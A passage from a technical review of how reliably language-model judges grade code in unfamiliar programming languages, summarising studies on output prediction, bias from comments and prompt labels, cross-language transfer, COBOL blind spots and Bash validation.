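SURGE also includes 150 proofs in Lean, about half of them correct. The models had to predict whether each proof would pass and, if not, where it would fail and with what message. Stronger models often reported errors in correct proofs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, while accepting every proof would have scored about 50%. A judge that is weak in a language may reject good code as well as accept bad code.

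Prediction has improved a great deal since then, at least in common languages. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models on 400 cases in Python and C++. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93% of the outputs correctly when the input led to a short run and 77% when the same programs ran for longer. With minimal reasoning, it predicted 46% and 33%. Teams often save money by running a judge with little reasoning, and these results suggest that such a judge will often be unable to tell what the code does. Every model did poorly on some programs, such as a long routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, where the best result was 6 correct answers out of 120.

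### Familiar symbols with unfamiliar meanings

A judge can more easily go wrong when a rare language gives a well-known symbol a different meaning than when the syntax is visibly unfamiliar. For example, `x[-1]` returns the last element of a list in Python, but in R it returns everything except the first element.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply unfamiliar rules to a familiar-looking language. They gave models short programs in a small C-like language, along with its formal rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. Then they changed the rules, such as by making `+` mean subtraction. o3-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 41% with one way of writing the rules and to 63% with another. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got at least 97% right, but on very long, computer-generated programs its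 accuracy fell from 69% to 26% with the first way of writing the rules. Most of the models could match a rule to its description almost perfectly, so they understood the rules they failed to apply.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study using the same small language, tests a task closer to judging. Open models had to say whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. The researchers made five versions of each of 491 valid programs, seeding one fault in each version, such as a division by zero. On medium-length programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was right 98% of the time under the normal rules and 75% of the time when symbols had swapped meanings. For example, when `*` means division, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero but looks like a harmless multiplication.

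Across all versions of the rules, the same model accepted 695 faulty programs of medium length, or about 14% of those it saw. These account for most of its 822 errors, but five in six programs were faulty, so it had far more chances to accept a faulty program than to reject a correct one. The models in this study are fairly small, and real languages rarely redefine the plus sign. Still, a team that puts the rules of its company's language in the judge's prompt should check that the judge applies them, especially where they contradict Python.

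### Can a model judge code that it cannot write?

A model's low scores at writing a language may understate how well it can judge code in that language. A model writing Gleam has to get every bracket and function name right, but a judge usually sees code that has already compiled. Syntax causes most failures in unfamiliar languages, so the compiler has already checked much of what the model doesn't know. An off-by-one error is much the same in Gleam as in Python, and a Python programmer can often follow a Lua program without being able to write one. A model that solves 1% of hard Gleam tasks could still be a useful judge of Gleam.

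This argument works better for algorithms than for libraries. After the Cangjie syntax summary removed most of the foreign syntax, the largest group of failures, at 35%, came from library functions that the models had invented or called incorrectly. A compiler catches a call to a function that does not exist, but it usually accepts a call to a real function that behaves differently from the Python function of the same name, so the judge has to know the difference.

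General programming skill helps a judge least with conventions. A judge can program well and still not know that `-mtime 30` needs a plus sign before the number to match files modified more than 30 days ago, or that a certain bank never rounds an amount before the final step.

High writing scores can also mislead, even when agents don't use Python to get around the language. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta trained a model on step-by-step records of running Python programs. The model's score for predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 18.5%. If training can improve one skill without changing the other, a team cannot safely infer one from the other. Writing scores can help rule out an obviously unsuitable model, but the team also needs to test how well the judge reads code.

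### A short probe

A team can do this with about 60 questions, 20 each on syntax, output prediction and convention. For the first two groups, the compiler or interpreter supplies the answers, so nobody needs an expert. Convention questions need a specialist or a written style guide. Here are some examples for Bash:

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does `bash -n` accept `if [ "$n" -gt 3 ] { echo big; }`? | No. Bash needs `then` and `fi` here; the braces come from C. |
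| Output | What does `echo $((010 + 1))` print? | 9, because a leading zero marks an octal number. |
| Convention | Which is better in a script: `cd "$dir"; rm -rf ./*` or `cd "$dir" && rm -rf ./*`? | The second. If `cd` fails, the first deletes the files in the wrong folder. |

The questions should make the judge apply a rule, since the models Thimmaiah and colleagues tested could recognise rules they did not follow. It helps to write the questions in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, `echo $((10 + 1))` tests whether the judge can do the sum without an octal number. Half of the syntax questions should have the answer "yes", so that a model that guesses will get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. The team should ask each two-option convention question with the options in both orders to expose position bias.

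It is best to write new questions, because a model may have seen published ones along with their answers. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, tested GPT-4o-mini on public exercises in eight languages and estimated that leaked solutions accounted for 37% of its performance, compared with 16% for the choice of language. The model is old and the estimate is rough, but any public set of exercises carries this risk. The team should also note the version of the language, because in a young language an answer that was right last year may be wrong now. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), for example, ties its Cangjie benchmark to version 0.53.13.

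The judge should answer the questions with the same reasoning setting, reference material and tools that it will have when grading. Asking similar questions about Python gives a baseline. If the judge correctly predicts 19 of 20 outputs in Python but only 9 of 20 in the rare language, its trouble is probably with the language.

The right response to a low score depends on which kind of question the judge got wrong. Mistakes on syntax questions matter least, provided a compiler checks every program first. A judge that predicts outputs badly should not decide whether a program is correct without test results or the output of an actual run, which helped GPT-4 so much with shell commands. A judge that fails only on conventions may still be able to assess what the code does, while a specialist reviews the rest. None of these studies measured how well such a probe predicts a judge's accuracy, so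 a judge that does well on it still needs testing on real programs with known faults.

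## Comparing judge accuracy across programming languages

A judge that accepts a COBOL program that adds up the wrong field may have misread the COBOL, or it may miss such mistakes in every language. A team needs to know which, because adding a COBOL manual to the prompt could help in the first case but would do little in the second. To find out, the team needs to compare the judge's error rate in a language the judge knows well with its error rates in other languages.

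### Errors in a well-known language

Judges make plenty of mistakes even in Python. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 of them on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. Some pairs are complete programs, some are repairs of a faulty program, and some are test cases. One answer in each pair is right, as shown by tests or known outputs, and the judge has to pick it. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results, in percent:

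| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 | 75 | 67 | 72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 58 | 53 | 55 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without long reasoning, did only a little better than guessing. Qwen3 8B, a small model that reasons at length, beat the 56% average of Self-Taught 70B, a much larger model that Meta trained specifically as a judge.

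The judges date from 2024 to mid-2025. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since, so a good judge today would probably score well above 82% on the same pairs. Its accuracy may rise less on code written by newer, better models, because their mistakes are subtler. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored close to 100% on an older benchmark whose wrong answers came from weaker models such as GPT-4o.

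Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Given only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in 73% of the pairs it had written itself. The Gemini pairs include more hard problems, which may explain much of the gap. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall by almost 18 points even when the programming language stays the same, so a similar drop between Python and COBOL would not prove that the language caused it.

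The judges did worse when they scored one program at a time. Jiang and colleagues had ten open models rate each program from 1 to 5. Qwen3 32B gave the correct program the higher score in 39% of pairs, the faulty one the higher score in 11%, and both the same score in 49%.

The pairwise test prompted general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing the two answers. This could make them less accurate in a rare language, because a model that solves 1% of hard Gleam tasks would nearly always compare the answers to those tasks with its own faulty solution.

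### Comments, names and labels

Judges also react to features that have no effect on what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 contest programs by human programmers in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, with 200 correct and 200 faulty ones in each language. They removed all comments and then added misleading comments, random variable names or unused functions. GPT-4o, one of six judges in the study, reacted as follows in Python:

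| Change to the program | True pass rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

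A two-word comment made GPT-4o accept almost half of the faulty programs. Most of these changes move both pass rates in the same direction, so they make the judge more lenient or stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

The effect hardly varies by language. Averaged over all judges and changes, accuracy shifted by 7.4 points in C++, 7.7 in Go, 7.8 in Java and JavaScript, and 8.0 in Python. So if a confident comment sways a judge grading COBOL code, the cause is probably a general weakness of the judge.

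The weakness may still do more damage in a rare language, where the judge has less understanding to set against a misleading comment. A study of labels in the judge's prompt gives some indirect support for this. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, took the pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added notes about the two answers, such as one calling the first answer a refined version of the other. The table shows how often Qwen3 4B, a small open model, chose the correct repair:

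| Difficulty | "Refined" answer | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct one | 94% | 98% |
| Easy | Faulty one | 96% | 94% |
| Hard | Correct one | 43% | 62% |
| Hard | Faulty one | 55% | 37% |

The note changed accuracy by two or three points on easy repairs and by about 18 on hard ones. Code in a rare language might be hard to judge in the same way, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a general Qwen model in the study returned a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs. Larger models can be swayed too. A note saying that the first answer had rich formatting and trivia lowered a GPT judge's accuracy on test cases from 77% to 63%.

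Longer code can also make judges more lenient. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false pass rate rose from 37% to 53%. COBOL is wordy, so a judge might be more lenient with it for this reason alone. However, the study only compared longer and shorter versions of the same Python programs.

The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging. This cut the average shift on faulty programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, but the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67%. The test cases existed only in the judge's reasoning, and running them might have helped more.

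### The same judge in different languages

The unaltered programs in the same study allow a rough comparison between languages. Since half of them are correct, overall accuracy is simply the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and faulty programs:

| Judge | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 72% | 77% | 69% |
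| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 66% | 66% | 62% |

All four judges are least accurate on JavaScript, although few languages have more public code. The cause may be the programs rather than the language, because each language's set contains different submissions. With 400 programs per language, a difference of two or three points could also be due to chance.

The judges differed much more from one another in strictness. GPT-4o accepted 84% to 90% of the correct programs in these four languages and 37% to 43% of the faulty ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% to 67% of the correct programs and 15% to 27% of the faulty ones. The two have similar accuracy, but GPT-4o would let through far more faulty code.

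A judge's strictness can also change with the language. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models grade 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some by people and the rest by the same eight models. The judges saw only the task description and the code. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, got these results:

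| Language | True pass rate | False pass rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo was stricter in Python than in Java and also worse at telling correct code from faulty code. If the amount of public code determined how well a model judges, it should have judged Python code more accurately. But the Java and Python tasks are different, and many depend on other code in their projects that the judge may not see.

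Errors in the tests may also have played a part. Before the experiment, Crupi and colleagues checked the 230 tasks per language in their source benchmark. The official solution failed its own tests in 20 Java tasks and 39 Python tasks. In another 26 Java tasks and one Python task, a function that did nothing useful passed. They removed these tasks, but a set with so many broken Python tasks may well contain others that the checks could not detect, and each of those would make the judge look less accurate than it is.

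The eight judges are old, and the smaller ones were close to useless, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The change in strictness from one language to the other may still apply.

### Judge scores, human scores and tests

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model judge with human annotators in six programming languages. The benchmark tests code completion, in which a model fills a gap in a program. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each completion up to five points for relevance to the surrounding code and up to five for helpfulness. Three annotators independently scored 450 of the completions, 75 in each language.

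The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' average. This statistic is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.74 in C# to 0.87 in Python. With 75 completions per language, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.61 to 0.83 for C# and 0.80 to 0.92 for Python. The judge probably agrees less with the annotators on C# than on Python, but the size of the difference is unclear, especially since these are the extremes of six languages.

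In 50 cases, the judge's score differed from the annotators' by more than two points. The judge scored too high in 31 of these, most often because the code looked right but contained a subtle logical error, such as a loop that stops one step early. It scored too low in 19, including six completions that used unusual but correct idioms. In a rare language, many ordinary idioms might be unfamiliar to a judge.

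Kumarappan and colleagues also ran tests on every completion. The table compares pass@1 with the judge's average score out of ten for five of the nine coding models:

| Coding model | Python pass@1 | Python judge score | C# pass@1 | C# judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.6% | 6.05 | 33.7% | 6.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.1% | 6.00 | 9.9% | 5.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2% | 6.22 | 43.7% | 9.75 |
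| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.5% | 4.93 | 18.6% | 7.54 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 44.6% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed less than half as often in C# as in Python, yet its judge score was more than two and a half points higher in C#. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed about equally often in both languages, but its judge score was three and a half points higher in C#. Anyone who relied on the judge would conclude that both models are better at C# than at Python.

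The most striking case, Mistral Medium 3.5 in C#, is probably the least informative. Its completions had a similarity of zero to the reference solutions, so they may have been empty or damaged by the time the researchers measured them. If the judge received intact versions, the high score it gave them may have been correct.

The judge was instructed to rate relevance and helpfulness, and Kumarappan and colleagues expected its scores to differ from the test results. Still, a team could easily read 9 out of 10 as a sign that the code works. The judge's scores agreed well with human scores, but the team could not have spotted the mistake from that agreement, because the annotators were rating usefulness too.

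### Training in one language and judging in another

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) studied how well a judge trained to grade code in one language grades code in others. The judges were reward models, which return a number instead of a written verdict. The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. In each pair, one version is better on one criterion (correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security). The model is right if it gives that version the higher score.

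The largest Themis model scored between 90% and 95% in all eight languages, with Python near the bottom and Java at the top. Other reward models varied more. One from Nvidia, based on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 70% in C#, 73% in Python and 85% in Go. Paul and colleagues call the differences between languages modest for most models. Some of the differences come from the mix of tasks, which varies by language. The benchmark has 188 pairs in C#, many about readability, and over 2,500 in Python, many from programming contests.

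Their transfer experiment controls for this by keeping the test fixed and changing only the training data. They trained a model with eight billion parameters four times, each time on 50,000 preferences, which are pairs labelled with the better version. One set covered all eight languages, one only high-resource languages, one only Python and one only Java. The resulting models had the following accuracy, in percent:

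| Language judged | All languages | High-resource | Python only | Java only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| JavaScript | 83.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Java | 87.1 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 87.9 |
| Go | 88.0 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| C | 84.6 | 82.5 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| C++ | 83.6 | 82.3 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| C# | 82.9 | 81.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Average, including Ruby | 85.3 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 81.4 |

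The model trained only on Python scored 86.0% in Python but about 70% in C++ and C#. Guessing would score 50%, so its advantage over chance fell by almost half in those two languages. The average of 78.6% partly obscures this drop because it counts every pair equally and almost three in ten pairs are in Python. Training on all eight languages lowered accuracy by less than one point in Python and raised it by about 13 points in C#.

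Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to type systems. Python, JavaScript and Ruby check the types of values while a program runs, whereas Java, C# and the others in the table check them beforehand. The Python-trained model's results fit this explanation well, since it kept most of its accuracy in JavaScript and Ruby and lost a lot in the other languages. The Java-trained model's results fit less well, because it did better in Python than in Go, which checks types beforehand as Java does.

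The researchers also write that the differences between languages are small for all four models. That is a fair description of the model trained on all the languages, but hardly of one that scores 16 points lower on C# than on Python.

The results probably understate the loss in a rare language. All four versions started from Qwen3, which had already been trained on large amounts of code in common languages. The experiment therefore removed examples of grading in C#, but not what the model had already learned about C#. For Gleam or a company's own language, the model would lack both the grading examples and the earlier training on the language.

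Accuracy fell more when the criterion changed than when the language changed. A version trained only on preferences about correctness scored 90% on correctness, 62% on readability and 59% on speed, while the full model of the same size scored at least 84% on all three. A judge that reliably assesses whether code works may therefore be close to guessing when it assesses whether code is well written, which matters for languages whose conventions few outsiders know.

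*DevBench* and *Themis* provide evidence about differences among languages that models handle fairly well. Neither tests a rare language, and their evidence does not extend to hardware description languages or the languages of industrial controllers. Researchers have tested judges separately on COBOL and Lean.

### A parallel from human languages

Fu and Liu (2025) studied an analogous problem in human languages. They tested model judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, which means that the judges' verdicts often changed with the language. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts, here one set per language. Kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge could make the same mistake in all 25 languages.

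The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* adds that judges are least consistent in low-resource languages and often overestimate how well models perform in them. If the same holds for programming languages, a judge grading code in a rare language is more likely to accept bad programs than to reject good ones.

Judges' tendency to pass faulty work in unfamiliar human languages may not carry over to programming languages. Programming languages share loops, conditions and algorithms, so a judge can understand more of an unfamiliar one than it could of an unfamiliar human language. In the Lean experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the models also made the opposite error, often reporting faults in correct proofs. A team should therefore measure how often a judge passes correct code as well as how often it passes faulty code.

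### Moving a judge to another language

A team that has validated a judge in Python can reasonably assume that the judge will have the same general weaknesses in COBOL or Gleam. Hiding the author's name and removing claims such as "correct code" makes sense in every language. In CodeJudgeBench, removing all comments from Python code lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%. In a rare language, though, the comments may be the part of the program that the judge interprets most accurately.

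A judge's pass rates may differ between languages. Suppose that a coding model writes 100 programs in Java and 100 in Python, and that half of them are correct in each language. With the pass rates that Crupi and colleagues measured, GPT-4-turbo would accept 61 of the Java programs and about 40 of the Python ones. The coding model would look much worse at Python, although the whole difference would come from the judge. A team that compares languages by a judge's scores needs to measure the judge's pass rates in each language and correct for them.

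If no graded programs exist in the target language, a similar language is probably a better stand-in than Python. Gleam checks types before a program runs, so the transfer experiment suggests validating the judge in Java or C#. The error rates measured there would still be a guess at the rates for Gleam, and probably too low.

It is better to have the judge grade solutions to the same tasks in both languages. Giagnorio and colleagues translated benchmarks that make this possible for Gleam and MoonBit. The team would keep only programs that compile, run the tests, and compare the judge's verdicts with the test results. If the false pass rate is 20% in Python and 45% in Gleam, the judge's general weaknesses can account for about 20 points of the Gleam rate, and the other 25 come from Gleam itself or from faults that are harder to spot. Choosing similar faults in both languages helps to separate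 these two causes. The gap could be wider on real Gleam projects, because translated tasks leave out much of what is peculiar to a language.

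## Finding what the judge misses and supplying it

People who know the language have to read a judge's verdicts beside the code to learn which faults account for its false pass rate. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues did this at IBM for judges that grade COBOL, then tried to help the judges catch the faults they had missed by adding hints to the prompt (*Beyond Blind Spots*, 2026).

### Six blind spots in COBOL

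The researchers had a Mistral model write 100 COBOL programs with realistic faults, which experts confirmed. Two judges, one based on Llama 3 405B and the other on the same Mistral model, graded the programs. The experts looked for faults that the judges kept missing and sorted them into categories, which they revised over several rounds. IBM had already tuned its judges with expert help, so careful prompt writing had not been enough to prevent these misses.

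Several of the categories concern IMS, IBM's database and transaction system for mainframes. The examples here are simplified:

| Blind spot | What it concerns | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Interface usage | Calls to other programs | The program passes two parameters to an interest routine that expects three. |
| Error handling | Status codes and return values | The program reads a file and uses the record without checking that the read succeeded. |
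| Resource handling | Data that the system manages | The program opens and closes a dataset that the system opens and closes by itself. |
| State management | Checkpoints, commits and rollbacks | A payment job saves its position through the wrong control block, so it may not restart properly after a crash. |
| Access logic | Keys for finding records | The program looks up an account with a value it copied from the branch number. |
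| I/O configuration | Setting up files | The program writes to a file that it opened only for reading. |

Much of this knowledge concerns the mainframe rather than COBOL. A judge could know the grammar perfectly and still not know which datasets a program must leave alone. Froimovich and colleagues also warn that language models often know too little about mainframe software such as CICS. Fandina and colleagues do not report how often the judges missed each category, so a team cannot tell from their table which gap to close first.

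### Why judges overlook these faults

Many of the faults are omissions. These two lines add a customer's balance to a running total:

```
READ CUSTOMER-FILE
ADD CUST-BALANCE TO WS-TOTAL
```

Both lines are correct COBOL. But if the program has a status field for the file, it keeps running after a failed `READ`. The previous customer's balance may still be in memory, in which case the program adds it a second time. The fault is a missing check of the status field before the addition.

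Language models have trouble noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. On code changes from GitHub, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 40%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are actually missing. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%, but those lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out in the code.

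Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by about 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to one another, because a missing line leaves nothing to relate to. The models tested are old by now, but they had the complete document to compare with, whereas a COBOL judge has to identify without one that a status check belongs between the two lines.

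In a more recent study of medical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also found that judges missed omissions more often than other errors. They compared correct notes with copies that contained one error. When the error was something added or altered, eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. All eight answered without extended reasoning.

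Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts a note should contain and then check for each one. A single prompt that did this flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones, while the best of the eight original versions that gave a score had flagged 8% and 6.5%. The new prompt also allowed the judge to reason, which may account for part of the improvement, and it still missed almost two thirds of the incomplete notes. A judge of medical notes can take its list from the recorded conversation, but for COBOL an expert would have to write the list, with items such as "after every `READ`, the program checks the status field".

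Fandina and colleagues also found that the judges struggled when a fault depended on distant lines or on the order of execution. A COBOL program declares its files near the top and may not use them until hundreds of lines later. The `PERFORM` statement runs a named paragraph from elsewhere in the program, so code does not always run in the order it is written. A judge may see the paragraph that opens a file above the one that reads it and miss that the program runs them in the opposite order. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models predict a program's output less accurately when the program runs for longer. But Fandina and colleagues inferred these causes from reading verdicts and did not test them separately.

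### Putting a checker's findings in the prompt

The IBM team used the missed faults to write a rule-based checker for more than 30 types of error. It prints a short message for each fault it finds, and these messages go into the judge's prompt as hints. A hint such as "no status check after the `READ` in line 210" directs the judge to a specific place, so it doesn't have to work out what might be missing.

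For the test, the Mistral model wrote 100 new programs, each with several seeded faults, and experts again confirmed the faults. Four judges from IBM's production system graded the programs. The judges were based on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, all open models from 2024 or 2025. Each judge graded the programs without hints, with hints added to the prompt, and with hints plus an instruction to address each one in detail.

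Without hints, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the issues. With hints, they found 48% to 74%, depending on the judge and the prompt, and gpt-oss-120b did best. Most of the improvement came from faults that only the checker had found before. The paper is inconsistent about where the hints go, placing them at the top of the prompt in one passage and at the end in another, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both positions.

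The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They did not know how many faults each program really had, so they used the number of different issues that the checker (C) and the unaided judge (J) reported between them:

total = |C| + |J| − |C ∩ J|

Suppose a program has ten faults and the checker finds four. The judge reports six issues. Five are real, including one the checker also found, and the sixth is a false alarm. Together they report 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 distinct issues. The judge gets credit for six of the nine, or 67%, although it found only half of the real faults.

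The total omits faults that both overlook, and the judge's false alarms count as successes. The total also includes each judge's own findings, so it differs between judges and the four judges' percentages are not strictly comparable. The seeded faults might have provided a more reliable total, since experts had confirmed them.

A team could score 100% on this measure without putting any hints in the prompt, by printing the checker's findings next to the unaided judge's, because the total consists of exactly those two lists. The hinted judges scored 74% or less, partly because they no longer reported everything they had found on their own. Hints can, however, add an explanation of each fault and a second opinion on the checker's alarms.

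To measure how much the judges lost when given hints, Fandina and colleagues used a model based on gpt-oss-120b to search the hinted verdicts for the issues that the same judge had reported unaided. It found 70% of them for DeepSeek-V3, 67% for gpt-oss-120b and only 45% for the weakest judge. The researchers conclude that the hints drew the judges' attention away from other issues. This is plausible, but a judge would probably report somewhat different issues if it graded the same program twice without hints, and the study did not test this. Some of the lost findings may also have been false alarms. Elsewhere the researchers describe performance on these issues as stable or slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 30% or more.

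All the test programs had faults, so the study cannot show how often a hinted judge rejects correct COBOL. The false alarm rate can be high even when a judge catches nearly every fault. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) tested three judges on short descriptions of programs in PL/SQL, Oracle's database language. The judges flagged at least 99% of the descriptions with a seeded fault, but also 21% to 39% of the clean ones. A simple rule that flagged every description below a certain length did about as well, because the researchers had made many of the faults by leaving something out.

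### How models respond to hints

Newer models can also stop looking for problems once they have dealt with the hints. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that develop games, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after covering the issues it had been told about, while Claude Opus 5 usually went on to find others. These agents were repairing code rather than judging it, but a judge could do the same. A team can guard against this by running the judge once without hints and once with them, then combining the findings. This doubles the cost and produces more false alarms for somebody to sort out.

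A hint that reports a problem is safer than one that reassures. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) asked 11 configurations of language models whether C and C++ functions had a security flaw, and added true and false notes from a program-analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note. False notes that a check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The models often repeated these notes as fact and moved on.

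When Liu and Gao asked one of the models, deepseek-chat, to check each note in a separate call, it rejected 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. Showing the judge the results of these checks raised its accuracy on flawed functions with false reassurances from 54% to 66%. For another model, qwen-plus, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Telling the judge in the main prompt to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help.

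IBM's hints report problems, which makes them the safer kind. A team should not add a line such as "no errors in file handling" when the checker finds nothing, since it detects only some of the possible errors. The judge may also reject true warnings, as deepseek-chat did with 45% of the true concerns in the separate calls. False alarms could do more harm in COBOL than in C. To dismiss one, the judge has to recognise the check that the hint reports as missing, and a judge with little knowledge of IMS may not be able to.

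A fixed checklist is easier to supply than a checker. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes CodeJudge, which puts a list of common programming errors in the judge's prompt. But such a list does not point to a particular line, and it can give false confidence. In a small pilot by Liu and Gao, deepseek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without help. When it had to work through a checklist drawn from the analysis tool, it did so in only five or six, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

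Checking against a list helped with medical notes, where the list covered nearly everything the note should contain. A list of COBOL faults will always be incomplete, so it is safer to have the judge check each item in a separate call and grade the whole program without seeing the list.

### Two ways to judge a Bash script

Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, changed the judging procedure instead of adding information about the code. They used 150 Bash tasks from IT operations: 50 that call for general one-line commands, 50 for one-line system administration commands, and 50 for more advanced Bash features. An IBM model, Granite 34B Code, wrote a solution to each task, and the researchers ran the solutions to see which were correct. The judge saw only the task and the code.

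Their first method, bidirectional functionality matching, has three steps:

1. The model lists the functions that the task requires.
2. It describes everything that the code does.
3. It compares the two lists in both directions, to see whether the code does all that the task requires and whether the task calls for all that the code does.

The reverse comparison catches actions the task didn't ask for. If the task is to delete old log files, `find /var/log/app -mtime +30 -delete` deletes them but also deletes every other old file in the directory. A judge that only looks for the required functions would accept the command.

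The other method replaces the description with pseudocode, a structured outline in plain language. For example, a long pipeline of Bash commands might become "FIND all files under /home, GET their group ownership, COUNT occurrences of each group". The judge then decides whether the outline covers the task's requirements. This is meant to let it assess the logic without misreading Bash's dense syntax.

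Both methods usually agreed with the test runs more often than ICE-Score did, with a gain of up to 8%. ICE-Score is an earlier judge that rates code directly. Functionality matching tended to do slightly better than pseudocode, and combining the two often helped a little more. On a set of 50 tasks, a difference of eight percentage points is only four scripts, so the advantage could be smaller on other tasks.

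The list of requirements can itself be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the group that owns the most files under `/home`. The model's list begins with checking that `/home` exists, which the task does not mention. The script happened to include this check and passed, but an equally correct script without it might have failed.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the judge's feedback helps a model repair its code. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt, after the model reviewed its own work, and after it received feedback from the judge:

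| Coding model | Tasks | First attempt | Own review | Judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 86 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | Administration | 72 | 76 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | Advanced Bash | 68 | 72 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Administration | 52 | 64 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Advanced Bash | 46 | 52 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | General | 76 | 76 | 80 |
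| Mistral Large | Administration | 66 | 70 | 76 |
| Mistral Large | Advanced Bash | 54 | 58 | 58 |

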